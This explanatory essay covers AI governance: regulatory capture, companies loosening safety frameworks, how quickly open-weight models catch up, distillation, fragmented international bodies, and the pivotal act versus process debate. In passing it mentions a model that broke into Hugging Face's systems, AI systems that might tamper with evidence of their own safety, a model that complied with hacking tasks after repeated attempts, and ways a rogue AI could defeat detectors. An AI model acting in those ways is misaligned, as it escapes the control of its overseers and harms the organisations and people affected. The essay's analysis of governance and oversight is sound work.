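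A House committee's 2020 report cited a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39% of the responding employees who did checks for the FAA said they perceived undue pressure. These employees were supposed to represent the public, but Boeing paid them and set their deadlines. Boeing also had a strong commercial reason to avoid crashes, but this did not prevent crashes that cost it more than $20 billion.

An AI regulator would start in a worse position than the FAA, which had thousands of staff and decades of accident reports but could still miss the importance of a change that the manufacturer played down. The White House Accord's auditors will have neither the staff nor the records, and the companies they audit will be their clients.

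### Whether safety rules protect the incumbents

Capture can also make rules too strict. In the economist George Stigler's classic 1971 account, established firms welcome regulation because it keeps out new competitors. R Street, an American free-market think tank, applies a version of this to AI, using an old story about bans on Sunday alcohol sales. Baptists supported the bans on moral grounds, and bootleggers supported them because they shut their legal competitors for the day. In R Street's version, sincere safety campaigners are the Baptists and large AI companies are the bootleggers.

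Safety laws can favor some developers over others. If compliance costs every developer $20 million a year, a company with $10 billion in annual revenue spends 0.2% of it on compliance, while a company with $100 million spends 20%. A law that required every developer to be able to withdraw its models would in effect ban open weights, because nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. That would benefit companies that sell access to closed models.

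But there is less evidence that AI companies want this. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which itself opposes a central AI regulator, observes that technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules to shut out competitors. Most of Wei and colleagues' interviewees feared weak rules or none, and only three discussed companies using AI policy against competitors. One of the three thought companies did not yet have this aim because they were not yet making money from their products. The leading developers now earn billions of dollars, so that reason no longer applies.

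The campaign money is mixed evidence for Stigler's account. OpenAI's president helped fund the larger network, which supports lighter rules, the opposite of what that account predicts. Anthropic's support for stricter rules fits the account better, but it also fits a sincere belief in the danger. Motives are hard to establish, so it is more useful to ask whether a rule's burden is proportionate to the danger. The same $20 million would add only 2% to the cost of a billion-dollar training run, and California's SB 53 places most of its duties on large developers. If a small developer's open-weight model could cause a catastrophe, restricting it would not be capture, even if a larger rival profited.

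### Lowering safeguards because rivals do

Erosion needs no lobbying. Some developers have reserved the right to judge their own safeguards by those of their rivals.

| Company | How rivals' behaviour affects its safeguards | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | It may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | In the April 2025 framework, which OpenAI was still applying in September 2026 |
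| Google DeepMind | It may defend a release on the ground that the model adds little to the risk from competitors | Added in version 3.0 of its framework |
| Meta | Its threshold counts only dangers that its model would "uniquely" make possible | In the framework that SaferAI assessed |
| Anthropic | It promises, under certain conditions, to match rivals' stronger protections | In force since version 3, replacing a clause that let it lower its own |

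Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's clause drew criticism when it appeared. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company began rewriting the whole framework in August, after one of its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. But OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, still applied the existing framework and linked to the 2025 announcement that contains the clause.

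To see how such clauses can affect safety, suppose three firms have safety levels of 80, 70 and 60, where higher is safer. The table compares the results if each firm matches the weakest of the three and if each matches the strongest.

| Event | Levels if firms match the weakest | Levels if firms match the strongest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 80, 70, 60 | 80, 70, 60 |
| The firms match | 60, 60, 60 | 80, 80, 80 |
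| One firm slips by 10 | 60, 60, 50 | 80, 80, 70 |
| The firms match again | 50, 50, 50 | 80, 80, 80 |
| One firm improves by 10 | 60, 50, 50 | 90, 80, 80 |
| The firms match again | 50, 50, 50 | 90, 90, 90 |

If firms match whichever firm has the weakest safeguards, the shared level can fall but never rise, because a firm that restores its safeguards will lower them again to match the others. If they match the strongest instead, a slip lasts only until the next round and every improvement spreads.

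Real clauses are milder than the first rule, because they allow a firm to lower its safeguards but don't require it to. OpenAI also attached four conditions. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, check that this did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. If two firms both held to that last condition, neither would lower its safeguards to the other's level.

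That protection fails if firms misjudge one another, which is likely when many safeguards are secret. Suppose two firms' safeguards both score 80, and each firm wants to stay 5 points above its rival but underestimates the rival's score by 10. Each thinks its rival is at 70, so it drops to 75. Each then thinks its rival is at 65 and drops to 70. Both firms keep weakening their safeguards while each believes it is the more careful one.

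Matching the strongest safeguard also has a drawback. A rich developer could repeat the bootlegger's strategy by adopting a safeguard that only it could afford and obliging its rivals to follow. Anthropic's promise to match a better safeguard includes a cost limit, which helps protect against this.

### Vague words and quiet revisions

A developer can also weaken its framework through vague wording, without mentioning rivals. In SaferAI's study, every company scored below 25% for defining acceptable risk in terms that outsiders could check. Words such as "severe" leave the company to decide whether it has reached its own limit. xAI said that it "may" shut a system down temporarily if the risks were "material and unjustifiable", so it could leave the system running as such a risk grew without breaking its promise.

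Stelling and colleagues also compared successive versions of two frameworks.

| Company | Earlier version | Later version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| xAI | Outside experts would test its safeguards | It may give outside experts unredacted documents |
| xAI | It would notify law enforcement immediately | It may notify law enforcement |
| Google DeepMind | One threshold gave doubling the 2020–2024 pace of AI research as an example | The threshold refers to "historical rates", with no figure |
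| Google DeepMind | It named three internal councils that oversee the framework | It refers to an "appropriate governance function" |

Neither company gave a clear justification for these changes. Some may be harmless, since a company can simplify a document while its staff work as carefully as before, but outsiders cannot tell which ones are. Small changes also add up. If each revision removed 5% of a safeguard's remaining strength, no single revision would look alarming, but ten would remove about 40%.

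Changes inside a company are even harder to follow. The Financial Times reported that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, notes that OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. Reading the framework could not settle the matter, because a company can reassign the people who carry out a policy without changing its text.

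### Remedies and their limits

The matching example suggests rules that can only be tightened. Such rules would stop a slide, but they would also lock in mistakes, such as a test that turns out to measure the wrong thing. Developers would probably also promise less to begin with if they could never relax a promise. A more workable version would let a developer strengthen its safeguards at once but weaken them only after a delay and with the consent of an outside body, which would then become the obvious target for capture.

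Paying auditors from an independent source would make capture less likely. An auditor with four equally large clients loses a quarter of its income if one takes offence and leaves, and there are few other frontier developers to replace that client. A regulator could instead charge all developers a fee and assign the auditors itself. Wei and colleagues recommend independent funding for universities and think tanks as well. Companies could still lobby the legislators who set the fee, and the auditors would still come from the same small community of experts as the people they audit.

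Publishing the reasons for every change is easier to carry out and to agree on. SB 53 already requires it, and Anthropic published long explanations when it dropped its promise to pause. Readers could then argue about whether the change was justified without first having to discover it, but the promise was still gone. Most of the people Wei and colleagues interviewed doubted that transparency would be enough to curb the industry's influence.

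Employees can reveal what a company does not disclose. In SaferAI's study, Anthropic and G42 scored 90% for letting staff report concerns, and Anthropic had promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop people from raising safety concerns publicly. OpenAI had a whistleblower policy but scored 25%, partly because its framework did not promise to protect staff from retaliation. Legal protection matters most at companies that offer none themselves. But a whistleblower still has to recognise the danger, and employees with valuable shares have a strong reason to believe their company is safe.

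Outside auditors can find problems that no employee reports, provided they see enough and can publish what they find. None of the twelve companies in SaferAI's study had committed to letting outside evaluators write their reports without interference. In September 2026, Altman promised outside evaluators "employee level" access to OpenAI, after Anthropic had made a similar pledge. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot in November with four respected organisations, including METR. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive than Altman had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the pilot because nobody had forced OpenAI to run it, but agreed that it fell short.

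OpenAI had also published its own principles for assessors, which, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, include giving the company time to fix problems before the assessors publish. That is sensible for a security flaw that criminals could exploit, but without a firm deadline it could also delay embarrassing news. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a useful counterweight, the right to explain publicly how assessors' access was limited. Apollo has secured this right for its team of six, which will spend four months inside OpenAI with limited access, so readers of its report should be able to learn what the team was not allowed to examine.

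## How gaps between rules defeat a collective process

Even a safeguard that nobody has captured or weakened restrains only the actors it covers. Governance is fragmented when it is divided into separate rules and bodies that leave gaps or conflict. Fragmentation can defeat a pivotal process because developers can move work to the place with the loosest rules, dangerous abilities can spread to people whom no rule covers, and governments can choose the weakest of several rival international bodies.

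### Moving to the most permissive place

Suppose a country's safety law ends some dangerous work at home. Let L be the share of that work that moves abroad instead of stopping, and let k be how dangerous it is there compared with before. The law then removes only

1 − kL

of the danger from that work. If 30% of the work moves and becomes twice as dangerous, the law removes 40% of the danger. If half of it moves, the law achieves nothing.

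Chinese companies have rented computing power in Southeast Asia to get around American chip controls, which is the clearest case so far of exploiting a gap between countries' rules. Moving a whole frontier developer would be harder, because it would need staff, chips and electricity in the new country. Laws that cover any company selling in a market, wherever it is based, also reduce what a developer gains by moving. The EU's AI Act is one example. But training and internal use are easier to move than customers, and a developer could lose control of its AI at either stage.

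Fear of losing the industry can lead a government to weaken a rule before any company relocates. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that at the Shenzhen summit, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control. A government that expects strict rules to help its rival will keep its own rules light, and the rival can reason the same way.

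### How quickly open-weight models catch up

An ability can also spread without its developer relocating. The developers of the most capable models keep the weights private, so these models are called closed. Once an open-weight model catches up, people anywhere can download it and get a similar ability.

Epoch AI found that open-weight models trailed closed ones by an average of four months in early 2026. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, measured hacking ability, and *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks.

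| Source | What it measured | Lag behind closed models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| AISI, for most of 2025 | Hacking | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
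| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |

The longer lag on private benchmarks may be closer to the truth, since developers can train on public test questions, deliberately or not.

AISI tested GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on 70 short hacking tasks and on simulated attacks. On the short tasks, it matched the best closed models from four months earlier. One simulated attack, on a corporate network, had 32 steps and would take an expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far in it as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. AISI cautioned that open-weight models might not repeat the unusually large jump that closed models made in April 2026. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models.

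Even so, if a closed model first gained a dangerous hacking ability on 1 January, AISI's range suggests that anyone could download a model with a similar ability between May and August. By comparison, California's safety law took 23 months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October test in which GLM-5.3 turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the updates, at a cost of about $1,000 per attack.

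Businesses want these models too. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, report that GLM-5.3 and another Chinese model, Kimi K3, can do many of the coding tasks behind Anthropic's rapid growth. Price is part of the appeal. One of AISI's simulated attacks cost about $85 to run with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026) describes a November report by the Republican chairs of two congressional committees. The chairs name Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor among the American companies using Chinese models. They call the trend a security risk and warn that removing the models later would take years. Companies that depend on a model will also have a reason to oppose laws against it.

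### Copying a model through its answers

Developers can catch up faster through distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. A developer sends a stronger model many questions x₁, x₂ and so on, and records the answers y₁, y₂ and so on. It then adjusts its own model's parameters θ to increase

Σ log p_θ(yᵢ | xᵢ),

where p_θ(yᵢ | xᵢ) is the probability that its model gives the recorded answer to each question. The developer never needs the stronger model's weights. A compute threshold can miss much of what it gains, because the threshold counts the computation used to train the copy, not the computation that produced the original. The original developer's classifiers don't come with the copy either.

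On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). The practice is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using it to build competitors. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) reports that in July Chinese officials defended it as a standard technique. An unnamed American official said Washington saw distillation as the main reason the gap between US and Chinese AI had narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

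### Why nobody can recall released weights

A developer that keeps its weights private can watch for misuse, repair its safeguards, ban a user or withdraw the model. As AISI explains, publishing the weights removes these options permanently. Before release, the developer can still train the model to refuse harmful requests, but users can often undo that training easily. AISI did not have to undo it for DeepSeek V4-Pro, which occasionally refused a hacking task but complied after a few repeated attempts.

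Suppose 10,000 people have downloaded a dangerous model, and 99.9% of them delete it after a recall. Ten people still have the model, and any of them can publish it again. Officials therefore have to act before release, for example by requiring tests or forbidding publication.

A ban on all open weights would block valuable uses. Organisations can run open-weight models without sending their data to a developer, and researchers need the weights for some kinds of safety work, including AISI's own. A ban on only the most dangerous models would preserve most of these uses, but somebody would have to recognise the danger in time.

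### Rules that serve the rivalry

China proposed its own export controls on 16 October 2026. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) describes a draft covering 23 AI technologies, including some used in models, agents and computing clusters. The controls would apply when a Chinese company deployed a model containing restricted technology abroad, but not when foreigners used the model through a website, app or programming interface. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), in the state-run Global Times, reports that the draft would also ban exports of core technology from large models trained on key sensitive state data.

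Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) describes the revision of China's export controls as routine and not directed at any country. China's commerce ministry said the controls were partly meant to prevent misuse, such as AI that writes and modifies malicious software by itself. But the draft exempts technology that is already public and simplifies licensing for open-source exports, so it would do little to stop the spread of open-weight models. It seems better suited to keeping selected Chinese technology from competitors.

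American policy has a similar problem. Preventing distillation would help the United States compete with China and also improve safety by slowing the spread of dangerous abilities. But the House chairs also want to build up American open models as an alternative to Chinese ones, which would give people everywhere more capable models to download.

### One international body or many

A single international body might prevent some of these conflicts. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) uses the history of other treaties to compare one central institution with many separate ones.

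| Consideration | Which it favours | Reason or example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Political power | One body | The World Trade Organization is so strong that environmental negotiators avoid conflicting with its rules |
| Cost of taking part | One body | Poorer countries and charities cannot attend every meeting |
| Speed and flexibility | Many bodies | A 1947 tariff agreement among 19 countries took 8 months, while a later one among 125 took 91 |
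| Strictness and membership | Many bodies | Negotiators weakened the Paris climate agreement so that the United States could join |
| Choice of forum | Either | Countries can escape a strict forum or leave one that is stuck |
| Coordination | Either | One body can avoid contradictory rules, but separate bodies sometimes adapt to one another |

The Montreal Protocol illustrates the coordination problem because it encouraged companies to use HFCs, which warm the climate, while other negotiators were trying to limit global warming.

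The choice of forum can help or harm a collective process. Rich countries moved negotiations on intellectual property from a UN trade body to two other bodies, although poorer countries objected. But campaigners frustrated with slow arms talks moved to a new forum and obtained a treaty banning landmines. For AI, a government that opposes binding limits could attend only meetings that produce nonbinding declarations and still claim to be cooperating.

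Cihon and colleagues warned that a badly designed single body could be "a fate worse than fragmentation", because it might block better efforts. They did not conclude that one body would be better than several, and recommended watching whether the existing bodies contradict one another, cooperate and fill gaps.

### Who is missing

Six years later, there are more bodies to monitor. Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, compared fifteen AI institutions and agreements, including a new organisation that China proposed in July 2025. The table shows some of these, along with the US–China dialogue.

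| Body or agreement | Who can take part | Who or what is missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| G7 Hiroshima Process | Countries with shared values | China |
| Council of Europe AI convention | Countries with shared values | China |
| International Network of AI Safety Institutes | Countries with shared values | China |
| BRICS statement on AI | Members of the BRICS group | The United States |
| UN dialogue and scientific panel | Any country | Military AI |
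| WAICO, as proposed | Any country | An official list of members, as of June 2026 |
| US–China dialogue | The two powers | Every other country |

None of these can order a developer to stop a training run. WAICO would not require its members to share political values, and it would focus on development and access to AI. That could attract poorer countries, since six of the eight Western-led bodies in the study scored zero for attention to the global divide in AI. But as of June 2026, nobody had settled who would pay for WAICO or how it would make decisions.

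*High vs. Low AGI* (2025) argues that better institutions cannot fix fragmentation over strategically important AI, because rival states are building opposed security systems with incompatible aims. Cihon and colleagues also acknowledge that the underlying problem may be geopolitical. Yet rivals can cooperate on a particular danger if both fear it enough, as the United States and the Soviet Union did to limit the spread of nuclear weapons.

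### Ostrom's case for overlapping authority

Elinor Ostrom's research on shared fisheries and water offers the best reply to those who want a single authority. She found that many overlapping centres of authority often manage such resources well. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) applies her work to AI. Separate bodies can start without waiting for a global agreement, try different rules and copy what works. *From Firms to Computation* (2025) adds that many centres are harder to capture than one, though Cihon and colleagues point out that a powerful company can afford to send people to every forum.

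Overlap also provides backup. If three regulators watch the same developer, and each independently has a 50% chance of noticing and stopping a dangerous project, the chance that all three fail to stop it is 0.5³, or 12.5%. But if ten regulators each supervise a different developer, and each independently has a 90% chance of preventing a catastrophe there, the chance that all ten succeed is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%.

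Ostrom's argument therefore works for a weakest-link problem if every dangerous actor answers to several authorities, any one of which can stop it. A Californian company that sells in Europe and buys chips made in Taiwan comes fairly close to meeting this condition, because three governments have some power over it. A secret military laboratory with domestic chips may answer to only one government, and a person running downloaded weights at home may escape notice.

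Learning from experiments also requires surviving the failures. If one village overfishes its lake, other villages can learn from the mistake, but a failed AI rule could cause a catastrophe everywhere. Regulators can still experiment safely with audits or incident reports. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) suggests a reasonable division, in which countries coordinate on existential risks and basic rights but otherwise keep different rules.

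### What a US–China agreement would close

The present US–China talks would close few gaps. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that the two countries plan to share testing methods and set up the incident channel they agreed on in September. Public statements do not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). After the Shenzhen summit, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This agreement is broader than the countries' 2024 one on nuclear weapons, but it does not limit which AI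 systems anyone may train or release.

A binding agreement with inspections could do much more, because the two countries are home to most of the frontier developers and the makers of the leading open-weight models.

| Gap | What the two powers could do | What would remain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Work moves abroad | Apply the same limits at home and withhold chips from countries that refuse them | Hidden chips and countries with their own supply |
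| Developers release new weights | Forbid their developers to publish dangerous models | Developers elsewhere, such as Mistral in France |
| People already have the weights | Restrict access to large clusters | Copies that people can run on their own computers |
| Developers distil closed models | Require developers to check customers and watch for copying | Buyers who hide behind other customers |
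| Governments choose weak forums | Press their allies to join one set of rules | Countries that resist both powers |

Published weights and distillation could also help a developer in another country catch up sooner than the couple of years Scher and colleagues expect, because the developer would not have to start from nothing.

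## Whether a pivotal process is a plan or a hope

The United States and China could close many of the gaps between national rules, but neither has agreed to do so. Since 2022, critics of the pivotal process have complained that its supporters describe a safer world without explaining how to reach it or what would happen to anyone who refused to take part.

### Who runs the emitters

Critch's example of a safer world was an AI immune system, meaning a far more secure internet with electromagnetic pulse emitters ready to disable rogue AI. In the comments under Critch's *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), Yudkowsky asked him to define "way more secure". He also asked who would run the emitters, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what violence they would use against countries that refused monitoring. He called the operators a global dictatorship and asked whether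 they would send AI drones to kill political leaders who opposed the plan, and whether they would stay friendly to their own citizens.

Yudkowsky said he called his own example "burn all GPUs" to be frank about how frightening such measures are. "It's easy for things to sound less scary when they're vague," he wrote. Nobody could tell whether Critch's proposal was less frightening until Critch made it more precise.

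Critch deliberately set some of these questions aside. But if a country refused the emitters, somebody would have to persuade or force it to accept them, and force would bring back the fear and hostility he wanted to avoid.

Another commenter, an engineer with the username anonymousaisafety, thought that a non-nuclear pulse weapon would still need an explosive charge, so the "emitters" would amount to missiles. A network based in the United States might then have to fire one into China or Russia. False alarms would also be a serious problem, because a network that watched a billion computers and wrongly flagged one in ten million each year would fire at 100 innocent targets a year.

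Another commenter suspected that any system complex enough to detect a rogue AI could also be hacked. In response, the engineer proposed having many computers inspect internet traffic. They could send only short, fixed-format alerts to a supervising computer with no outside connection, and a person would review each alert before anyone acted. Hacking one of the inspecting computers would then allow little more than raising a false alarm or suppressing a real one. Still, the engineer doubted that "evidence of a rogue AI" described any recognisable behaviour.

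The other commenter shared that doubt and replied that every detector would have a weakness. A crude detector would either shut down nearly everything or miss a rogue AI, depending on how easily it was triggered. A precise detector that engineers never updated would have to recognise kinds of AI that did not exist when they built it. If they kept updating it, a rogue AI could attack the people and software that supply the updates. The exchange supports Yudkowsky's complaint, because each added detail exposed a decision the vague version had hidden. It also shows that some of the problems become smaller once somebody works on them.

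### Two meanings of "safer"

Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at MIRI, welcomed the discussion of processes but thought something more like a single act would probably be necessary. He worried that processes would become like Rube Goldberg machines, which do a simple job through a long chain of steps. He thought the extra steps and actors would obscure the part of the plan that saves the world, making flaws harder to spot. They would also encourage design by committee and cause delays that could doom a project that might otherwise have succeeded.

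Bensinger also challenged Critch's claim that a process is safer. "Safer" can mean "less likely to cause a bad outcome" or "less likely to be followed by one". When American regulators blocked COVID-19 tests early in the pandemic, they reduced the chance that a faulty test would hurt someone, but the lack of testing did much more harm.

A made-up example shows how much this matters. Suppose a single project has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe itself. Otherwise it has a 60% chance of ending the danger, and if it fails, other developers cause a catastrophe with probability b. The total risk is

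0.1 + 0.9 × 0.4 × b.

Suppose a distributed process has only a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, but otherwise succeeds only 20% of the time. The total risk is then

0.01 + 0.99 × 0.8 × b.

If b is 80%, the total risk is 64% with the process and 39% with the project. If b is 10%, the risk is 9% with the process and 14% with the project. The two are equally good when b is about 21%. So people who expect disaster by default will tend to prefer an act, and more optimistic people a process, even if they agree about everything else. Critch would presumably dispute the 60%, since he thinks a lone project provokes resistance.

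Bensinger estimated that if anything saves the future, there is about a 2–5% chance that it will be a pivotal process. The commenter who argued with him at greatest length gave the same range for planned pivotal acts. Neither offered a calculation, so the figures are useful mainly as a measure of how much the two disagreed. Bensinger also thought Critch was wrong to discourage talk of pivotal acts. He argued that people should be able to discuss a pivotal act openly beforehand, even if there were only a 10% chance that they would need one.

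### Whether small steps add up

Bensinger's opponent replied that the search for pivotal acts is too narrow. It excludes, for example, a process with an 80% chance of getting 20% of AI developers a year to take safety seriously, and small shifts that together change how everyone behaves. If the first process worked and changed a fifth of the remaining careless developers each year, 67% would have changed after five years and 89% after ten. But the last holdouts would probably be the most reckless, and might account for most of the danger.

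In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, an April 2026 essay, Yudkowsky argues that small steps do not add up for AI as they do for the climate. Preventing one coal-fired power plant leaves the world slightly cooler, but in his view shutting down 5% of AI research would only delay everyone's death by less than 5% of the remaining time. If dangerous AI were three years away, the delay would be less than two months.

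This argument treats the extra time as almost worthless. Two months could matter if they let a law take effect before a dangerous model existed, and several short delays could add up to a useful one. But Yudkowsky is right that delays alone do not end the danger, because somebody eventually has to be able to stop every developer.

The two sides also disagreed about how AI would progress. Bensinger expected AGI to arrive as an invention that works once its makers find the missing piece. He thought physics, chemistry and biology use many of the same mental skills, so an AI that mastered one would probably do well at the others, and people would have to act fast. His opponent expected smoother change, which many small efforts could steer, and suspected that people on each side chose arguments to fit their intuitions. Since then, AI has improved quickly but fairly steadily on METR's measure,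 which so far supports the opponent's view. A jump could still come later, and even without one, a doubling every 3.6 months leaves little time for small efforts to work.

### Vagueness on both sides

Pivotal acts are vague too. "Burn all GPUs" leaves open how an AI would destroy the chips and what would stop factories from making more. Bensinger preferred a gentler example, in which an AGI helps build software copies of human brains. Thousands of fast copies of the best thinkers would then watch the world's AI projects and intervene before any became dangerous. Yudkowsky's questions to Critch apply almost unchanged to this example. Bensinger did not explain who would choose the thinkers, or what they would do about a project in a country with nuclear weapons.

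One commenter did see an advantage in the cruder example, because it is clear why the world is safe from an AGI if nobody else has the hardware to build one. The commenter said nobody had described a process that would clearly lead to such a world, and wanted the debate to turn to a specific, "non-placeholder" proposal.

Critics of pivotal acts answer that planning around a clearly defined action may be what the writer David Chapman calls a "wrong-way reduction", which replaces a messy problem with a tidy one that is harder to solve. Destroying every AI chip, for example, is easy to describe but may require a more powerful and dangerous AI than a set of overlapping safeguards would. Supporters reply that defining the action clearly only reveals how hard the problem already was, and that a vague plan seems easier because nobody has examined it.

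Another commenter thought that a developer with an aligned AGI could ask it whether an act or a process would be better. That assumes the developer would follow its advice, and it doesn't help in the years before anyone has such a system. The commenter accepted that people could attempt a process in those years, but thought a huge technical project to solve alignment would be much more likely to succeed.

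### Five questions for a plan

The call for a specific proposal suggests a test. A plan should explain who acts, what they do, what triggers the action, how others would find and punish a breach, and how the arrangement ends. In the table, "Yes" means the answer is precise enough for an outsider to check whether people followed it.

| Question | Critch's immune system | Anthropic's industry-wide recommendations | Draft treaty by Scher and colleagues |
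| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who acts? | No: unnamed states and companies | Partly: frontier developers, with unnamed third parties to judge them | Yes: the United States and China first, then other members |
| What do they do? | Partly: they secure the internet and install emitters | Partly: they make a "strong argument" that they have contained each danger | Yes: they keep training and chip clusters within stated limits |
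| What triggers action? | No: equipment appears to be running rogue AI, which nobody has defined | Partly: a model reaches a threshold of ability or use, which may be hard to detect | Yes: a training run or cluster exceeds a numerical limit |
| How do others find and punish a breach? | No | Partly: third parties review the arguments, but there is no set penalty | Yes, though either leading power could probably block a finding against itself |
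| How does it end? | No | No | Partly: it suggests conditions but leaves the details open |

The example's poor result is unsurprising, since Critch meant it only to illustrate a distinction. But it describes the task too loosely for anyone to judge how hard it would be, so it cannot support his claim that a process would be easier than an act.

Some of Anthropic's recommendations are strict. Once AI can automate AI research, a developer should show that even a team backed by a major state could not steal or misuse its models to cause a catastrophe. It should also prevent its own staff, including its chief executive, from doing so. By then, AI systems might produce much of the evidence about their own safety, so the developer should consider carefully whether those systems have tampered with it.

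But a developer can comply only if somebody decides what counts as a strong argument. Anthropic acknowledges that one developer's idea of good risk assessment may differ greatly from another's, and would leave the decision to third parties, ideally through government regulation. Anthropic is vague because it does not yet know which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, and a precise rule might require the wrong test. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay on the policy, describes a hope that such voluntary practices would be useful whatever governments did. The practices would set a minimum for regulation if political will was strong, and might be the best protection available if it was weak.

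The draft treaty's main gap is that it doesn't settle when its restrictions would end. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting them after years of success in alignment research and broad agreement that the methods work on superintelligence. Leaders might also want to deal with unemployment and concentrated power first. The proposal leaves open how many years of success would be enough and who would have to agree.

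The test measures clarity, not merit. A detailed plan for a world dictatorship could pass all five questions.

### The critics' own process

The clearest of the three proposals came from the critics' side. Researchers at MIRI, which Yudkowsky co-founded, wrote the draft treaty. They thank Bensinger for his feedback but note that the people they thank do not necessarily endorse their views. Under the treaty, many governments would act together by agreement, so it fits Critch's definition of a pivotal process for countries that joined willingly. Yudkowsky himself accepts nothing weaker than a global shutdown. According to The Decoder's *If anyone builds it, everyone dies, researchers warn*, he called anything else "a sad little consolation prize".

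The treaty answers most of the questions he put to Critch. The United States and China would run it. Inspectors would watch only the data centres that hold specialised chips. Countries that tried to build superintelligence would face sanctions and, as a last resort, attack.

In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky gives an example of that last resort. If North Korea built a secret data centre with stolen chips, he argues, other countries should first demand that it shut the site down. If it refused, they should destroy the site with conventional weapons, even though North Korea is believed to have about 50 nuclear bombs. He doubts that North Korea would retaliate with them.

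He defends this as the force of law, which people can predict and avoid, as they avoid prison by paying their taxes. Clear warnings can also prevent wars. He cites a view that Hitler invaded Poland partly because he mistook the polite wording of British warnings for weakness. A commenter on the essay objected that governments often use force unpredictably because they make exceptions to their own rules. This objection applies to the draft treaty, since a member could attack before facing the Council's review.

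Yudkowsky also says nobody knows that a ban would require a worldwide tyranny. In the 1940s and 1950s, he writes, some people thought that only a world dictatorship could keep every country from building nuclear weapons, yet governments greatly slowed their spread without one. He did question Critch about a global dictatorship, but Critch's plan would require different monitoring. Critch's network would have to watch household devices, whereas most people could obey a ban on secret data centres without noticing it.

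The difference lasts only while dangerous AI needs a lot of specialised hardware. So if the treaty's limits on research fail, Yudkowsky's question about watching every computer will apply to it.

Being explicit also makes a proposal harder to defend politically. In 2023 Yudkowsky wrote that countries should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" to enforce a ban. Opponents then claimed he had called for "bombing datacenters", leaving out both the ban and the governments enforcing it. Any politician who supports such a treaty will have to defend its worst case. Critch's proposed immune system is easier to like partly because he didn't describe its worst case.

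### Detail without political will

The political will to adopt the draft treaty is still missing. Scher and colleagues believe leaders would act if they understood the risk, but someone can take the risk seriously and still reject a halt. Amodei, who runs one of the two leading developers and has warned about AI's dangers for years, wrote in November 2026 that pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable". He fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first, expects great benefits from it, and believes developers can build it safely.

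Amodei proposes slowing down instead, in three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access employees have, democratic governments would work with industry to control the pace of AI, and the United States would seek safety agreements with China while keeping its export controls. He also outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and a slower pace at the frontier. Work on the first step has begun, while work on the treaty has not. But someone will still have to answer the same five questions about the speed limits, including who sets them and how to measure speed.

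A plan's chance of ending the danger is the chance that governments adopt it, multiplied by the chance that it works if they do. Suppose governments have a 2% chance of adopting a treaty that would work 80% of the time, and a 50% chance of adopting a weaker plan that would work 4% of the time. The treaty then has a 1.6% chance of ending the danger, and the weaker plan a 2% chance. If the treaty's chance of adoption doubled, its chance of ending the danger would rise to 3.2%, higher than the weaker plan's.

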